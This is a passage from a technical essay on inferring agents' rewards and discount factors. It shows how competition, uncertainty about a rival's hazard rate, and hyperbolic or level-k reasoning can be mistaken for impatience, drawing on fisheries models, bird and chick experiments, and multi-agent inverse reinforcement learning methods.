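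The agent may also be wrong about h. If a monkey with γ = 0.9 believes that h is 0.5 when it is really 1/3, its effective discount factor is 0.45. An observer who has measured h correctly will divide 0.45 by 2/3 and get γ = 0.675, which is plausible but wrong. An underestimate of h is sometimes easier to catch. A monkey that believes h is 0.1 has an effective discount factor of 0.81, and dividing by 2/3 gives 1.2, which is impossible. A monkey that is still learning about a rival will seem to become more or less patient from week to week as its beliefs change. If it is unsure of h, its discounting may look hyperbolic instead of exponential.

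Finally, the agent may be able to affect the risk. Suppose the monkey can protect one platform by sitting beside it, which lowers h there to 0.1. Its effective discount factor is then 0.81 for food on that platform and 0.6 for food elsewhere. An observer who fits a single discount factor to all the food will attribute the difference to the rewards and conclude that the monkey prefers whatever food it can guard. The observer can avoid this error by letting the chance of theft depend on the monkey's action, which includes the rival's effect in the transition probabilities.

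### Patient users of a shared stock

In a fishery, each user's catch changes what is left for the others. Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled two users of one fish population in *The Great Fish War*, and a later paper, *Fish Wars*, extended the model to any number of users.

N users share a stock x of fish. In each period, every user picks a catch c and gets a reward of log c, so doubling a catch is worth the same whatever its size. The next period's stock is (what is left)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. If α = 1, the fish do not reproduce. If α is lower, the stock regrows towards 1.

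To solve the model, suppose that the value of a stock to each user has the form V(x) = A log x + B. A user who takes the others' current catches as given chooses c to maximise

log c + γαA log(what is left)

At the best catch, one more fish caught is worth as much as one more fish left, so 1/c = γαA/(what is left). The value of A follows from a small experiment. If everyone takes a fixed share of the stock, raising log x by 1 raises log c by 1 today and the log of the next stock by α. Therefore A = 1 + γαA, which gives A = 1/(1−αγ). Substituting this into the condition for the best catch gives

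c = (what is left) × (1−αγ)/(αγ)

The N catches and what is left must add up to the whole stock, so

share left = αγ/(N − (N−1)αγ)

This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no user can do better by changing its own policy alone. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, it gives these results:

| Users | Share left each period | Each user's catch | Stock after five periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 9.1% | 37% |
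| 5 | 0.64 | 7.1% | 11% |

A sole owner leaves a share αγ, which equals γ here. An observer who saw only the stock and assumed a single owner would therefore infer γ = 0.64 when there were five users with γ = 0.9. The error can be larger when the fish reproduce. With α = 0.5, the stock settles at 45 per cent of its unfished level under one owner with γ = 0.9 and at 14 per cent under five users with the same γ. A sole owner would need γ = 0.28 to keep it that low.

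The share left has the same form as the monkey's effective discount factor. With five users and α = 1, the other four take 28.6 per cent of the stock each period, so the share left is 0.9 × (1 − 0.286) = 0.64. Measuring the rivals' catch therefore solves the problem here too.

The individual users are not behaving impatiently, which limits the resemblance. Each leaves 90 per cent of the fish that the others have not taken, just as a sole owner would. Rivals make a fish saved for later less secure, but they also make fish scarcer later, which makes each one more valuable. With logarithmic rewards, the two effects cancel. An observer who followed a single boat could make the opposite error and overestimate its patience. If the boat took 7.1 per cent of the stock and the observer assumed it fished alone, the estimate would be γ = 0.93.

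These results also assume that the users don't cooperate. In the equilibrium that Levhari and Mirman studied, each user responds to the size of the stock, not to what the others did before. Real users meet repeatedly and can punish anyone who overfishes. *The Great Fish War* (1982), a Caltech working paper, analysed this possibility with the theory of repeated games. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) gave conditions under which strategies that depend on past behaviour lead to an efficient outcome. If the five users in the example cooperated fully, they would leave 90 per cent of the stock, and an observer who assumed they were competing would conclude that γ was 0.98.

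### Shrimp boats in North Carolina

Huang and Smith (2014), in *The dynamic efficiency costs of common-pool resource exploitation*, fitted a model of this kind to six years of data on fishing decisions in the North Carolina shrimp fishery. According to UConn Today's *Fisheries Management Study Casts Aside Conventional Wisdom* (2014), the data covered every shrimp vessel that went out, with its equipment, catch and the price it got, along with daily weather, weekly fuel prices and closures.

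Their model is a dynamic game in which fishers repeatedly decide whether to go out, considering the other boats and a shrimp stock that nobody observes directly. An early version, in Huang's *Three Essays on Analyses of Marine Resources Management with Micro-data* (2009), combined two estimation methods. The first uses the observed frequency of each choice to simulate what a fisher could expect later. The second finds the profits that make the observed choices most likely. The aim was to estimate the fishery's profit structure, then compute how the boats would have fished under a policy that allocated vessels to particular times.

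Huang and Smith found that fishers put in more effort than was optimal early in the season. Ordinary impatience can hardly explain this. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, $100 earned a hundred days from now is worth $98.70 today, which is little reason to hurry. A fisher has a much better reason if other boats will catch any shrimp left in the water. An observer who ignored those boats might find that a daily discount factor of 0.99 fitted the rush, which would imply that fishers value money a year away at less than 3 per cent of its face value.

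Huang's dissertation estimated the losses at 17.39 per cent of the fishery's annual revenue, or 31.4 per cent of its profit before the cost of capital. *Measuring the Dynamic Efficiency Costs of Common Property Resource Exploitation* (Huang 2009), a conference paper from the same year, attributed 30.9 per cent of the loss to smaller harvests and 69.1 per cent to excess effort. When the final article appeared, Smith told Duke Today (2014) that better management could in some cases raise annual revenue by 20 per cent, and that profits could rise by up to 49 per cent on average under perfect conditions. UConn Today reported that the traditional approach, closing the fishery for part of the season, raised revenue by only 2 per cent.

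Boats that get in each other's way lose money that day, but Huang and Smith found that this congestion helps in the long run because it offsets some of the overfishing. Congestion also complicates any inference about patience. Other boats reduce a fisher's profit today as well as the stock tomorrow, so an observer cannot treat their number as affecting only the future.

*Non-Parametric Tests of the Tragedy of the Commons* (Banzhaf, Liu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the model assumes, but does not show, that fishers respond to one another as in a Nash equilibrium. The paper, which Smith co-wrote, presents a way to test such behaviour directly. The test assumes that each firm's share of the catch equals its share of the total effort, and that the cost of an extra unit of effort never falls as a firm does more.

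Some data are impossible under those assumptions. In the paper's example, two firms together earn 50 with efforts of 50 and 100, and later earn 350 with efforts of 70 and 60. The second firm cut its effort even though the average return on a unit of effort had risen from 0.33 to 2.69. For both choices to be optimal, an extra unit of effort must have cost that firm less than 0.33 at first and at least 0.385 later. But under those assumptions, an extra unit cannot cost more at the lower level of effort.

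Banzhaf and colleagues applied the test to Norwegian boats that catch cod and other whitefish, and found evidence against the model. They rejected the model more often for large vessels after 2003, when Norway gave those vessels individual fishing rights. This makes sense, because a boat with its own quota has less reason to race. The test does not involve discounting, and Norwegian boats may behave differently from shrimpers in North Carolina. Still, the result is a reason to treat Nash behaviour as an open question when an analysis relies on that assumption to distinguish rivalry from impatience.

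### Do competitors make animals impatient?

Biologists have suggested that animals discount delayed food because they may lose it before they can eat it, for example to a competitor. They call this the collection risk hypothesis. If this risk explains an animal's impatience around a rival, the animal should become more patient when the danger passes, but if competition has changed its preferences, it should remain impatient.

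In *Social influences on delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays*, Miller, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested the same birds alone and in company. A rotating tray brought each bird a less preferred food after 5 seconds and a better one after 15, and the bird could take only one. In some trials, they let in a second bird just before the first food arrived. This was either a competitor, which had beaten the first bird to food in earlier tests, or a non-competitor, which had not.

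| Birds | Delayed choices, alone | With a non-competitor | With a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five jays | 68 of 80 | 54 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| Six crows | 95 of 96 | 96 of 96 | 95 of 96 |

The jays' behaviour looks like a response to risk, since it depended on which bird was present. The risk was real, because in 19 trials with a competitor, counting both species, the other bird took one of the foods or displaced the focal bird before it could choose.

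However, the figure for jays alone is probably too high. Each jay repeated the solitary test until it had made at least 13 delayed choices out of 16, and those successful sessions became its baseline. Some decline afterwards would be likely even if the jay had stayed alone. The comparison between competitors and non-competitors avoids this problem because Miller and colleagues varied the order of those sessions across birds. In that comparison, the number of delayed choices still fell by almost half.

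The crows may have expected less interference from a second bird. Their species is more tolerant of company, and the crows tested may have come from one family. Their compartments were also about twice as large as the jays', so the second bird may have taken longer to arrive. The experiment used only one pair of delays, so it cannot show whether the jays feared a loss at every moment of the wait or a single attempt at the end. Repeating it with a longer wait would help, because the risk would grow with the delay only if a loss could happen at any moment.

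Experiments on domestic chicks suggest a change in preferences. In *Social influences of competition on impulsive choices in domestic chicks*, Amita, Kawamori and Matsushima (2009) trained chicks for three days either alone or in groups of three that shared the food. The chicks could peck one bead for a single grain of millet immediately or another for six grains after a delay of up to 3 seconds. All the chicks then trained alone for another day and were tested alone. The group-trained chicks chose the six grains less often when there was a delay, and in the fitted model each increase in the delay deterred them about twice as much as it deterred the others. With no delay, both sets of chicks made similar choices, so the group-trained chicks did not simply value the larger reward less.

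No rival was present during the test. The training had not made longer waits riskier either, because the other chicks could take the grains only after they had been delivered. In a second experiment, the companions ate behind a transparent partition and could not take anything from the subject. Seeing them eat still made the subject choose the smaller reward more often later. Amita and colleagues concluded that collection risk did not explain the effect. They also cite an earlier experiment on jays that failed to support the collection-risk hypothesis, though in that experiment the experimenters ended the trials early and no competitor was involved.

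The effect builds up slowly. Amita and Matsushima (2011), in *Instantaneous and Cumulative Influences of Competition on Impulsive Choices in Domestic Chicks*, gave nine chicks the same choices with and without companions behind a partition. The chicks pecked faster with companions but did not detectably change their choices. They could still be sensitive to risk, because the companions could not steal anything and a chick that understood this had no reason to choose differently. With only nine chicks, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. A second experiment ran for about two weeks, and the delay rose or fell each day according to the chick's previous choices. All the chicks came to accept longer delays as they grew, but those that competed for food stayed more impulsive than those that did not. This impulsiveness did not get them more food, since chicks that more often chose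 the smaller reward got less.

Mizuyama, Uno and Matsushima (2016), in *Food variance and temporal discounting in socially foraging chicks*, found that chicks became more impulsive only if they had trained beside companions and the amount of food had also varied from trial to trial, so seeing competitors is not enough by itself. The variation made the impulsive choice even harder to explain, because the small reward failed to appear in about two thirds of training trials and the larger one in only 13 per cent. Chicks that were trying to avoid ending up with nothing should have preferred to wait for the larger reward.

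Mizuyama and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the collection risk hypothesis in its present form. They also mention a study by Takahashi and colleagues in which people thought delayed rewards were less likely to arrive, but those who thought so most strongly did not discount them more steeply.

The chick results are hard to explain as a response to risk at the time of the choice. Chicks may instead have evolved to grow up impatient when others feed nearby, because in nature the nearest bird gets the most food. All three chick studies came from one laboratory and mostly used delays of a few seconds, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a monkey deciding between platforms.

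If competition does have lasting effects, comparing choices with and without a rival still gives the correct current values of γ and h, but it cannot show what γ would have been without the earlier competition. Suppose growing up among rivals has lowered an animal's γ from 0.9 to 0.8, and a rival now adds a risk of h = 0.25. The animal has a discount factor of 0.8 alone and an effective one of 0.6 with the rival, so the comparison gives γ = 0.8 and h = 0.25, but not the earlier 0.9. Wild vervets have competed for food all their lives, so even their choices when foraging alone may reflect the influence of rivals.

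## Discounting that is not exponential

A constant risk of theft makes a monkey look less patient, but the weight it puts on food still falls by the same proportion with every step of delay, so its discounting still looks exponential. Skalse and Abate cite a long line of experiments in which a different curve fits people and other animals better. This is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay t the weight

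1/(1 + kt)

A larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1, a reward keeps half its value over the first step of delay, two thirds of what remains over the second, and three quarters over the third. Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, it keeps 90 per cent at every step.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler version. An immediate reward has weight 1 and a reward at delay t has weight bγ^t, where b is a number between 0 and 1 that penalises everything not available at once. (Economics papers usually write β for b and δ for γ.)

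Suppose a monkey can choose between food worth 1 and food worth 1.5 that comes one step later. The table gives the value of each, with the smaller food first.

| Discounting | Smaller food available now | Smaller food three steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | **1** against 0.75 | 0.25 against **0.30** |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, b = 0.6, γ = 0.95 | **1** against 0.86 | 0.51 against **0.73** |
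| Exponential, γ = 0.6 | **1** against 0.90 | **0.22** against 0.19 |

The first two monkeys plan to wait for the larger food, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. An exponential discounter never shows this preference reversal, whatever its γ, because three extra steps of delay multiply both values by the same number. Only exponential discounting has this property.

An observer who wrongly assumes exponential discounting will also get the reward wrong. Suppose a hyperbolic monkey with k = 1 values a larger reward at 2 immediately, 1 after one step and 0.67 after two. The method that worked for an exponential discounter then gives γ = 0.67 and R = 1.5. The observer could detect the mistake by testing longer delays, but it would take many trials. With σ = 1 and an immediate alternative worth 1, the fitted model predicts that the monkey will wait ten steps in 27 per cent of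 trials, while the true figure is 31 per cent.

### Agents that foresee their own reversals

A discount curve that allows reversals does not by itself determine what an agent will do. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining seems worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

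A naive agent does not foresee this change, so it joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent knows that it would go home and never joins. A resolute agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start, so it joins and exercises. All three have the same reward function and the same discount curve.

No exponential discount factor makes it optimal for the naive agent to join the gym and then not exercise. Joining is only worthwhile if the agent later exercises, and an exponential discounter who joined for that reason would go on to exercise. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to attribute the behaviour to noise, or to the agent valuing gym membership itself.

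### Uncertainty about a rival

Hyperbolic discounting can come from uncertainty about how dangerous a rival is, even though it looks like a weakness for immediate rewards. Suppose a monkey thinks the rival beside its food is equally likely to be bold, taking the food with probability h = 0.5 at each step, or timid, with h = 0.1. The food survives the first step with probability 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. If it survives, the rival is more likely to be timid, because a bold one would often have taken the food. The chance of surviving the next step therefore rises to 0.76, and then to 0.81 for the third. The weight on delayed food falls by a smaller proportion at each step, even though the true risk never changes.

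In *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998), Peter Sozou found beliefs that produce the hyperbolic curve exactly. Let the rival strike at a constant rate λ, called the hazard rate, so that the food survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). This is the continuous version of (1−h)^t, with 1−h = e^(−λ). The monkey does not know λ. Its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Averaging the survival probability over every possible λ from zero to infinity gives

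∫ e^(−λt) (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k)/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

A perfectly patient monkey (γ = 1) with these beliefs would discount hyperbolically. An observer who fitted the curve could not tell from its shape whether k measured the monkey's impatience or the rate at which it expected rivals to strike. If the monkey were also impatient, the weight would be γ^t/(1 + kt).

People may hold beliefs of this kind. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, found that people's estimates of the probability of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with the delay. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, argue that seemingly irrational shifts in patience are reasonable given people's beliefs about hazard rates. Neither paper shows that people would stop discounting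 hyperbolically if the uncertainty went away.

### What an agent should learn while it waits

A monkey that is unsure about a rival should learn from every moment the rival takes nothing. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) use this point to object to Sozou's explanation. After the food has survived for a time s, the monkey's discount curve is still hyperbolic, but with k/(1 + ks) in place of k. If k starts at 1, it falls to 1/4 after three time steps in which the rival takes nothing.

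The monkey in the earlier example prefers food worth 1.5 in four steps to food worth 1 in three. Three steps later, a monkey with a fixed taste for the present gives the larger food a weight of 1/2, which makes it worth 0.75, and takes the smaller food instead. A monkey that has been learning gives the larger food a weight of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, which makes it worth 1.2, and still waits. Sozou's model therefore does not explain preference reversals.

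Dasgupta and Maskin go further and say that it predicts the opposite, that the agent becomes more determined to wait. That depends on whether a single theft would remove both foods. If it would, the monkey's preference stays exactly as strong, since 0.30 is also 1.2 times 0.25. If each food faces a separate theft at the same unknown rate, the survival of both is stronger evidence that the rate is low, and the monkey does become more determined to wait.

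This suggests an experiment in which an unfamiliar rival is near the food and the monkey is offered 1 unit now or 1.5 units one step later, after uneventful periods of different lengths. A monkey with fixed hyperbolic discounting should make the same choice each time. One that starts with k = 1 and learns should take the smaller amount at first, then begin to wait for the larger one once more than one step has passed. A theft should make it less patient again, and so should replacing the rival with another stranger. The experimenter would also need to run the same periods with no rival, because a monkey may get hungrier as time passes, which could also change its choices.

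Rivals might still have shaped the discount curve of a monkey that failed to learn, because evolution could have given it a fixed degree of impatience that suited the average risk its ancestors faced. Dasgupta and Maskin take this view of preferences in general. They propose that reversals can arise even when the rivals' hazard rate is constant and known, if the food may become available early.

Their example is a blackbird choosing between raspberries and blackberries while crows threaten to eat the fruit. Suppose the raspberries are worth 1 and should ripen in 5 hours, the blackberries are worth 1.4 and should ripen in 10, and the crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 an hour. Each fruit also has a 5 per cent chance of ripening in any hour before its expected time. At the start, the raspberries are worth 0.65 to the bird and the blackberries 0.70. If neither has ripened after almost five hours,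 the raspberries are worth about 1 and the blackberries 0.93, so the bird switches to the raspberries. More of the blackberries' value came from the chance of ripening early, and part of that chance has now gone. Switching is the right choice, but an observer who overlooked early ripening would see a typical hyperbolic reversal.

### Inferring the curve from the timing of switches

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) assume that the observer knows the reward, and they infer the discount function from the moments when an agent changes its action. At such a moment, the old and new actions must be equally good, so the method searches for the discount parameters that minimise the squared difference between their Q values, summed over all the recorded switches.

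In the experiment above, the learning monkey switches from taking 1 to waiting for 1.5 after one uneventful step. Only k = 1 makes the two options equal at that moment. The inferred k is sensitive to the assumed reward. An observer who assumed the larger food was worth 1.6 instead of 1.5 would infer k = 1.5.

Schultheis and colleagues use a broader family of beliefs about the hazard rate, which gives the weight 1/(1 + t/c)^a. Sozou's curve is the case where a = 1 and c = 1/k. That curve falls so slowly that a steady reward lasting forever would have infinite value, so they keep a above 1.

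Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent could spend its income or save it and earn interest. It spent at first, then began to save as it came to believe that the task was unlikely to end soon. In the other, an agent moved along a line with a small reward nearby and a large one far away. They added noise to the switching times and compared the fit across a grid of values for a and c. In both tasks, the fit was good near the true values.

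This was a favourable test, because the simulated agents behaved exactly as the method assumes. They were resolute agents that measured delays from the start of the task, so they became more patient as time passed. The method would give wrong estimates for a monkey whose hyperbolic curve restarts at every choice.

### Inferring preferences and time-inconsistency together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer the reward and the discounting together. The unknowns are the value of each reward, the agent's discount rate k, the noise in its choices, its beliefs about the world, and whether it discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. Their program starts with uniform priors over a limited range and calculates the probability of each combination given the agent's actions.

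The actions are routes through a small imaginary town. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point. The program infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. Beth avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café, as a sophisticated agent would.

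In another example, an agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, by Beth's route. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model without time-inconsistency implies that the agent prefers doughnuts and that the café visit is noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the agent knew the town and showed them earlier trips suggesting that it preferred the café. These people rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people, who saw one route without this background and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer shop. For the agent that ate doughnuts twice, 54 per cent of 50 people thought it preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible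 with an even split. The agents were also invented, so agreement with people's guesses cannot show that the program recovers anyone's real preferences.

Rivals give an agent another reason to change course. A monkey that sets out for a distant banana but stops at the corn may have given in to temptation, seen another monkey coming, or changed its mind about how dangerous that monkey is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that methods like that of Evans and colleagues assume a policy that stays fixed over time.

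Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with known rewards and various biases. They found that treating a biased agent as merely noisy could give worse estimates of its reward than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. Modelling the bias approximately gave much better estimates. For example, when an agent planned a fixed number of steps ahead, an observer who wrongly assumed a low γ still did better than one who assumed only noise.

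A bias can even make an agent's reward easier to infer, if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so their behaviour gave almost none of the information needed to tell the functions apart. The behaviour of drivers who planned three steps ahead gave half of that information, because they went off the road to overtake only if they cared enough about speed.

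### Reward information that remains unrecoverable

As with exponential discounting, knowing the discount function is not enough to recover the whole reward function. Skalse and Abate prove this for softmax versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. They assume that the task always ends within a fixed number of steps and that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the agent's exact policy, as if from unlimited data. The proof covers any discount function that gives immediate rewards a weight of 1 and later ones a weight between 0 and 1.

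For naive and sophisticated agents, reward functions are again equivalent when their Q values differ by an amount that depends only on the state. No simple formula gives these reward functions, so the observer has to construct them by working backwards from the end of the task. Skalse and Abate leave the resolute case open, because a resolute agent's Q values depend on the time elapsed and the reward function does not.

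Their main theorem is about inferring a reward from an agent with one discount function and using it to predict what an agent with the same reward and a different discount function would do. If the two functions give different weights to a reward one step away, then every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent and different behaviour in the other. This holds in any environment where the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching some state before the end. If the two functions agree at one step but differ at a later delay within the task, the same problem still arises in some environments.

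The proof adds a number x to the reward for entering a state, then subtracts x divided by the one-step weight from every reward for leaving that state. In the gym example with k = 1, the one-step weight is 1/2, so adding 12 to the reward for joining requires subtracting 24 from the reward for each of the two actions at the gym.

| Action | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |
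| Join | −1 | 11 |
| Exercise | −16 | −40 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −24 |
| Enjoy the benefit | 30 | 30 |

Under both reward functions, joining and exercising is worth 1 at the start, and once at the gym, exercising is worth 1 less than going home. The naive, sophisticated and resolute agents each behave the same under both. But for someone with γ = 0.9, joining and exercising is worth 8.9 under the original rewards and −0.7 under the altered ones. An adviser using that γ would recommend the gym in the first case and staying at home in the second.

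Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL cannot identify the correct optimal policy for agents like these. Their conclusion takes exponential discounting as the standard of correctness, and the same difficulty arises between exponential discounters with different values of γ. An exponential discounter's own preferences can serve as a standard, because they do not change as time passes. Anyone who wants to help a hyperbolic discounter has to choose between its earlier and later preferences or use an outside standard. The theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment, so observing the agent in several might still narrow down the reward.

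The theorem matters for agents among rivals if the hyperbolic curve comes from fear of theft. A patient monkey that could lose the rest of its meal to an unfamiliar rival would then discount hyperbolically near that rival and hardly at all when alone, so a reward function that fits its choices near the rival may not predict its choices when it is alone.

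## Treating the rival as part of the environment

An observer can avoid mistaking fear of theft for impatience by including the rival in the model. The simplest way is to treat the rival as part of the environment, so that it affects what happens next but the observer doesn't have to explain its behaviour. The observer then only has to infer the focal agent's reward function and discount factor.

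### Averaging over the rival's actions

Let a_i be the focal agent's action and a_j the rival's. An observer who knows the rival's policy π_j can average the Markov game's transitions over it:

P_i(s′|s,a_i) = Σ π_j(a_j|s) P(s′|s,a_i,a_j)

The sum runs over the rival's actions. The result is an ordinary MDP, so the observer can use any one-agent method to infer the reward. If the rival also affects the focal agent's immediate reward, for example by taking a share of the food, the observer averages the reward in the same way. An average is appropriate because the two agents move at the same time, so the focal agent chooses before it sees the rival's action.

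Suppose a monkey with γ = 0.98 values a banana at 20 and corn at 1, and extra travel reduces its reward by 1 if it goes to the banana first. While the monkey eats one food, a rival takes the other with probability 0.1. Under the averaged transitions, if the monkey goes to the corn first, the banana is still there afterwards with probability 0.9.

| | Corn first | Banana first |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 + 0.98 × 20 = **20.6** | 20 − 1 + 0.98 × 1 = 19.98 |
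| With the rival | 1 + 0.98 × 0.9 × 20 = 18.64 | 20 − 1 + 0.98 × 0.9 × 1 = **19.88** |

The order reverses although γ is the same in both rows. The rival reduces the value of starting with the corn by almost 2, but the value of starting with the banana by only 0.1. Even a 4 per cent chance of theft would reverse the order.

An observer who left the rival out would need a γ below about 0.947 to explain the reversal, because only then is 1 + 20γ less than 19 + γ. The difference between 0.98 and 0.947 matters over long delays, since food 50 steps away keeps 36 per cent of its value when γ is 0.98 and less than 7 per cent when γ is 0.947.

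The state has to contain everything the rival's policy depends on, including which rival it is. Suppose half of the monkey's rivals never steal and the other half steal with probability 0.2. A monkey that can tell them apart starts with the corn when the rival is harmless and with the banana when the rival is a thief. An observer who pools all the rivals gets an average theft probability of 0.1 and predicts the banana every time. The observer would then have to attribute half of the monkey's choices to noise, even though the monkey made the best choice in every trial.

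### Counting what the rival does

The most direct way to estimate π_j is to count how often the rival took each action in each state. As with the risk of theft h, a precise estimate requires many observations.

An observer cannot learn from more data how the rival behaves in states that never occur. If the monkey always takes the banana first, the rival never has a chance to take an unguarded banana, so all the recorded thefts are of corn. A rival that takes 10 per cent of unguarded corn might take half of all unguarded bananas. The reward the observer infers depends on this unknown risk. With γ = 0.98 and a 10 per cent risk for both foods, a monkey that starts with the banana must value it at more than about 9.5. If the risk to the banana is 50 per cent, any value above 2.2 is consistent with the same choice.

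### One inverse problem for each agent

In a game with N agents, the observer can solve N separate one-agent problems, each time treating the other agents as part of the environment. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) analysed this approach in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They estimated each agent's policy by training a model to predict its actions from the state, then inferred each agent's reward while holding the others' policies fixed.

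They prove that the observed policies are then close to a Nash equilibrium under the inferred rewards. The result requires a one-agent method whose inferred rewards lead to behaviour about as successful as the observed behaviour. The observer never has to compute an equilibrium, which can take a lot of computation and may not be unique.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on Keep-Away, a simulated game in which one player tries to reach a landmark and the other tries to push it away. They measured regret, the most that either player could gain by changing its policy alone. Average regret was 0.067 for the learned behaviour, 0.011 for the original behaviour and 41.3 for random play. A method that solves for an equilibrium during learning had a regret of 0.033, and Fu and colleagues judged the two roughly equal. Low regret did not mean that their method had reproduced the original behaviour,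 since the player heading for the landmark scored −6.50 on average, compared with −3.84 originally and −3.94 with the equilibrium method.

The discount factor γ was an input, but it affects how much a poor estimate of the rival's policy can matter. Suppose the estimated probabilities for each of N agents are wrong by at most c in any state, and no reward exceeds r_max. Fu and colleagues show that these errors add at most 2Nc × r_max/(1−γ)² to the difference in total reward between the learned and observed behaviour. With two agents, r_max = 20 and c = 0.01, the bound is 3.2 at γ = 0.5 and 2,000 at γ = 0.98. The bound is uninformative at γ = 0.98 because an agent can collect at most 1,000 in total. The actual effect may be far smaller, especially in a task that ends after a few steps.

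Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, learn Q values that are already averaged over the other agents' actions. Their method updates every agent's policy as it learns, rather than estimating the others' policies in advance. They show that these averaged values satisfy the soft Bellman equation of the one-agent problem in which the others' policies are fixed. In simulations of gem collecting, cooking and driving through an intersection, the method often did more than two to five times better than earlier multi-agent methods at earning and recovering rewards.

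γ was again an input. In the driving task, it is the discount factor that makes the cars compete, since arriving sooner is worth more. An observer who supplied the wrong γ could therefore misjudge how much the drivers mind a collision.

### Level-k reasoning

An observer can also calculate the rival's policy from the rival's rewards, for example by level-k reasoning. Zheng's vervet study, which infers γ along with the reward weights, uses this method as an alternative to counting. A level-0 agent follows a simple rule and doesn't reason about what others will do. A level-1 agent responds as if the others were at level 0, a level-2 agent as if they were at level 1, and so on. In the quantal version, every response is a softmax choice. Each step is a one-agent problem with averaged transitions, because the previous step has already produced the rival's policy.

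For example, suppose two monkeys of equal rank choose at the same time between a banana worth 3 and corn worth 1. If both choose the same food, they fight and neither gets it. Let σ = 1, and let a level-0 monkey choose as if it were alone.

| Level | Expected chance that the other chooses the banana | Value of choosing the banana | Value of choosing the corn | Chooses the banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
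| 0 | ignores the other | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.36 | 0.88 | 37% |
| 2 | 37% | 1.88 | 0.37 | 82% |
| 3 | 82% | 0.54 | 0.82 | 43% |

The level-1 monkey expects a fight over the banana, so it usually settles for the corn. The level-2 monkey expects its rival to settle for the corn, so it usually goes for the banana. At higher levels, the probability of going for the banana swings less and approaches 62 per cent, the quantal response equilibrium.

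An observer who mistakes the monkey's level will also infer the wrong reward. The level-1 monkey values the banana three times as highly as the corn but chooses it only 37 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the monkey is at level 0 will infer that the banana is worth 0.48 to it, less than half as much as the corn. Watching the monkey choose without its rival would reveal the mistake, because it would then choose the banana in 88 per cent of trials.

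The starting rule also matters. If a level-0 monkey always left the banana to the other monkey, level-1 monkeys would be bold and level-2 monkeys cautious.

### Inferring rewards and levels together

The observer usually doesn't know an agent's level, but can infer it using Bayes' rule. Suppose a monkey in the last example is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 2. A level-1 monkey chooses the corn 63 per cent of the time and a level-2 monkey 18 per cent. After the monkey chooses corn once, the probability that it is at level 1 rises from 50 to 78 per cent, and after a second choice of corn it rises to 92 per cent.

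These figures depend on what each food is worth to the monkey, which the observer doesn't know either. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) presents a method for inferring rewards and levels together. The method calculates a policy for each level using the current reward estimates, updates the probability of each level from the recorded actions, then adjusts the rewards to make those actions more likely. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

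The method also infers attitudes to risk. In cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of choice under risk, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With the setting in Tian and colleagues' simulations, a 10 per cent chance of a gain counts as about 20 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as about 59 per cent. Underweighting a likely reward can look like impatience. If a monkey with γ = 0.98 judged a banana's 90 per cent chance of survival in this way, its effective discount factor would be 0.98 × 0.59 = 0.58. An observer who corrected only for the true risk would divide by 0.9 and infer γ = 0.65.

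In the simulations, two people had to leave a room by different doors without bumping into obstacles or each other. The level-0 rule was to give way, so level-1 agents pushed ahead and level-2 agents held back. When the agents judged risk accurately, pairs with one level-1 and one level-2 agent did best, and pairs with two level-1 agents did worst because each expected the other to yield.

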